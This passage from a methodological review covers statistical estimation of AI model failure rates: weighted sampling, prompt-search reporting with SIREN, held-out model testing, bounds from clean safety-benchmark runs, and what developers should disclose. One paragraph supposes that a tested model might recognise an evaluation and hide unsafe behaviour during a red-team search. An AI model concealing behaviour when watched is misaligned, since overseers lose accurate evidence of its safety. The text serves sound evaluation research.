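A method can sometimes find many failures and still estimate the failure rate well. On the maintenance task, MCUCB found 126 failures, compared with 80 for random sampling, and its error was only slightly larger (4.0 points against 3.4). MCUCB divides the items into groups, tests more items in groups where failures seem common or the rate is still uncertain, and then weights each group by its size. Pivotal sampling did badly at both aims in the table above.

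The gain from KCenterHT over random sampling varied a lot. Random sampling's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so going from 3.4 to 3.1 points is equivalent to sampling about 20% more items at random. On the maintenance task, the best risk score cut the error from 3.4 to 2.1 points, which is equivalent to sampling about 2.6 times as many. A team can't know in advance which risk score will do this well.

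The accuracy of the estimate also depends on how a team applies the weights. One standard formula divides the weighted failures by the known number of items in the pool, and another divides them by the sum of the weights in the sample. The second is slightly biased but less sensitive to a single item with a very large weight. Asgari and colleagues used both formulas with the same sampling method on a duplicate-code recognition task. With one risk score, the typical error was 34.9 points for the first formula and 6.3 for the second. With other risk scores, the two errors were sometimes about equal.

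These classifiers fail much more often than a typical chatbot. Even random sampling found 77 failures in 200 items. The study covers only tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, and the researchers leave code generation to future work.

Some methods use weights without random sampling. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) studies an AI agent that its developers keep changing. One of its estimators treats each selected question as the representative of a group and weights its result by the group's size. If an algorithm picks the representatives, the weights don't come from sampling probabilities, so they don't guarantee an unbiased estimate. Someone has to measure the error by comparing estimates with full runs of the benchmark, and the error measured on old versions of the agent may not hold for the next one.

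### Weights from a recorded selection rule

A benchmark's makers can also reweight results afterwards if they kept a record of all the candidates. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), models forecast events in simulated worlds, including games of FreeCiv, a strategy game about building civilisations. The researchers replayed each game 1,000 times from the same point, so they knew the probability of each event almost exactly. They then chose 750 questions with probabilities between 5% and 95%, taking equal numbers from five bands, although the probabilities in the full set of candidates clustered near the two ends of that range.

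Choosing questions so that their true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 can penalise good forecasters. Suppose that events happen 20% of the time on average and that the description of the game gives no further clue. The best forecast is then 20% for every question. On a benchmark chosen this way, a forecaster who always answers 20% has an average squared error of 0.173, while one who always answers 50% has an average of 0.083.

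To see how much this mattered, the researchers grouped questions by type, forecasting period and probability band. They weighted each question by the number of candidates in its group divided by the number selected, and rescaled the weights to keep the original mix of question types. The weights are only approximate because the selection also capped how many questions could come from one game or one type, so candidates in the same group didn't all have the same chance of being selected.

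Weighting can change other conclusions even when it hardly changes a ranking. The rankings of the 24 models in the two versions had a correlation of 0.98, and the models' average squared error rose only from 0.141 to 0.143. But the error for always answering 50% rose from 0.075 to 0.096, which shows how much that strategy had gained from the even spread. The correlation between the models' general capability and their ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones also fell, from 0.72 to 0.47.

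The researchers note that no weighting of the 750 questions can undo the decision to score rare, mid-range and near-certain events separately. They also selected questions by the truth about each event, without looking at any model's forecasts. The stable ranking is therefore not evidence that weights would matter little in a test suite made up of one model's failures.

### SIREN

Developers also search adaptively for a better prompt for a fixed model, and the highest score they find includes some luck. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method called SIREN for reporting results after such a search:

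1. The search ends, and the developer freezes a shortlist of prompts or programs.
2. The developer takes a pool of questions that the search did not use and splits it at random into two halves.
3. The scores on the first half determine a weight for each candidate, with higher scores getting larger weights.
4. The second half provides new scores, and SIREN averages these using the weights from step 3.
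5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4 with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and averages the results.
6. A bootstrap estimates the margin of error by randomly reweighting the questions 2,000 times.

Each question can affect the result through the weights if it falls in the first half, or through the scores if it falls in the second. The bootstrap accounts for both effects. It doesn't repeat the search, which would take a lot of compute, so its margin of error applies only to the shortlist that this search produced.

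The researchers tested SIREN on the maths and law questions in MMLU-Pro, with 11 open-weight models, four search budgets and two ways of searching for prompts. One was random search and the other was DSPy, a program that optimises prompts. The table gives the average difference from a reference score, in percentage points:

| Questions and search | Highest score on the shortlist | SIREN |
|---|---|---|
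| Maths, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 |
| Maths, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 |

The researchers also checked how often each method correctly showed whether the search had improved on the default prompt. Judged against the same reference, SIREN was right in 167 of 176 cases, and the highest score was right in 109.

This comparison favours SIREN, because the reference score assumes that the developer will use SIREN's weights to decide which prompt to deploy. Those weights are almost equal. By default, prompts that score 30% and 40% get weights of 47.5% and 52.5%. The reference score is therefore close to the shortlist's average, but most developers would deploy the best prompt.

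Zhang and colleagues also compared each method's estimate with the score that its own way of choosing a prompt would achieve on fresh data. The average error was 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN, and each method was right about the default prompt in 165 of 176 cases. The difference in the table evidently arises mostly because the two methods measure different things. Luck added little to the highest score in these experiments, though the researchers' simulations show that it adds more as the number of candidates grows.

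SIREN has a clearer advantage in measuring uncertainty when candidates are nearly tied. In a simulation, 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time when the method picked a single winner in each split, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% of the time with SIREN's gradual weights.

Like Thresholdout, SIREN deals with the choice of prompts, programs or models on questions that nobody selected for their results. A suite builder chooses the questions, so the method would have to change:

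- **For the source model's rerun rate**, the split would be between repeated answers. One set of answers would decide which items to keep, and another would score them. This removes luck but leaves the concentration of hard items, so the base failure rate would still require sampling weights or a fresh draw.
- **For claims about new models**, the split would be between models, with one group used to choose the items and the other to score them. The bootstrap would have to reweight models instead of questions, and its theory assumes a large pool, which is hard to get when the pool consists of independent models.

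In both cases, the builder would need a complete list of candidate items before scoring began. SIREN's guarantees don't cover a search that keeps generating new candidates, and Zhang and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Testing on models held out from construction

A builder who wants to claim that a suite finds weaknesses in models generally can follow the same steps as someone who trains a model and tests it on new data:

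1. Before the search starts, divide the available models into a construction group and a held-out group, keeping models from the same family together.
2. Search against several models in the construction group, and keep items by a rule written down in advance, such as "at least three of five models fail it".
3. Check the items for errors without looking at the held-out models' answers, and freeze the suite.
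4. Run every held-out model on the suite and on a random sample from the base distribution.

The random sample in step 4 shows whether a held-out model shares the construction models' weaknesses or is weaker in general. Khairy and colleagues' study of meeting assistants included two models the search had not targeted, but without those models' failure rates on ordinary questions, it is hard to tell how much of the result came from shared weaknesses.

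Step 2 uses several models because items that only one model fails are less likely to transfer. A strict rule also raises the share of faulty items, which makes the check in step 3 more important.

The number of held-out models limits the claim more than the number of items does. Suppose there are five, and all five fail more often on the suite than on the random sample. If the suite were no harder than ordinary questions and the models were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 32. That is reasonable evidence that some failures transfer, but five models can't show how the failure rate varies across hundreds of models. The evidence is weaker if some of the five are closely related.

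A builder with few models can repeat the whole search once for each model family, leaving that family out of the search and then testing it on the resulting suite. Each search produces a different suite, so the average result describes how well the construction method works rather than giving an estimate for any single suite. If the builder revises the items after looking at the held-out models' results, those models no longer count as held out, and the builder needs other models to test the revised suite.

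### When a test finds no failures

If a model has a failure rate *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. A team that sees no failures in 300 random conversations can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

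Kaur applies this to safety benchmarks. The last column shows how easily a model that does fail can get a clean result:

| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.7% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 items, and the largest of the eight suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100. For a product with a million conversations a day, even an upper bound of 0.06% on the failure rate allows up to 600 failures a day.

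Trials from the same template are not independent. If a suite has 25 variants of each template and the correlation between their results is 0.1, Kaur's formula divides the effective number of trials by 3.4. The 520 trials then provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends using a statistical model of the correlation to calculate the published figure.

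The bound also applies only to the distribution the items came from. Kaur found that prompts in the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks were, by one measure of wording, about three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. Finding no failures on such prompts doesn't bound the failure rate in ordinary use. The prompts may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur couldn't check this because no large public collection of real attacks exists.

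Testing a risky group of conversations more heavily can lower the upper bound on the rate of a rare failure. If a failure can happen only in the 1% of conversations that mention overdoses, 3,000 clean trials on those conversations limit its rate to 0.1% of the group, or 0.001% of all conversations. Random sampling would take about 300,000 trials for the same bound. But if the failure can also happen elsewhere, the team has to test the other 99% separately and add the two bounds.

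### When an adaptive search finds nothing

Someone who sends a model 100 prompts, choosing each one after reading the last answer, can't use the 3/*n* rule with *n* = 100. The prompts depend on one another, and Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial. To get a second independent trial, another tester has to start again without knowing what the first one learned. If one campaign finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the chance that such a campaign finds a failure is 95%. After five independent campaigns that find none, the bound is still 45%.

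A failed search can still be strong evidence that a model is safe if similar searches usually succeed on unsafe models and rarely on safe ones. With the success rates of 90% and 10% in Kaur's earlier example, two failed searches multiply the odds that the model is safe by 81. If the search succeeds on 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, even five failures multiply those odds by only about 7.6.

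Testers have to estimate both rates by experiment. For the first, they run the whole search on a model known to have the unsafe behaviour, preferably many times. If ten independent attempts all succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as 74%, by the same calculation as the 3/*n* rule. For the second, they need models that are acceptably safe. Kaur considers these harder to obtain because someone has to establish that they are safe without relying on the search.

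These rates can also be misleading if the tested model recognises the test and hides the behaviour during the search, but the known unsafe model does not hide it. The search is then less likely to succeed on the tested model than the control experiment suggests, so a failed search is weaker evidence of safety than the calculation implies.

### What a report should disclose

A builder can let readers judge a suite's score by publishing five things. The entries below describe the suite from the 10,000-prompt example:

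| Disclosure | Example |
|---|---|
| Source model | Name, version and settings of the chatbot, and of any model that edited prompts or judged answers |
| Number of queries | 10,000 prompts with one answer each, of which 360 failed |
| Selection rule | Prompts drawn at random from the logs; every prompt with a failed answer kept |
| Rerun rate | 118 of the 360 failed again (33%) |
| Results on held-out models | Model B failed 65 of the 360 and 36 of 1,000 random prompts; model C failed 36 of the 360 and 100 of the 1,000 |

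A reader can calculate the base failure rate of 3.6% from the second and third entries. If the builder had edited the prompts, the reader could not calculate this rate, but the number of queries would still show how hard the builder had searched. That number should include rejected edits and abandoned attempts. The last entry shows that model B shares some of the source model's weaknesses, while model C fails about 10% of prompts whether or not the source model failed them.

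The counts have to refer to the same unit. Kaur's example is the report Anthropic published with Claude 2, which states that four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the report doesn't say how many of them were harmful. A reader can calculate the share of prompts that led to at least one harmful response, about 1.2%, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what a user would experience.

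In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents gave enough information to work out how much the trials depended on one another.
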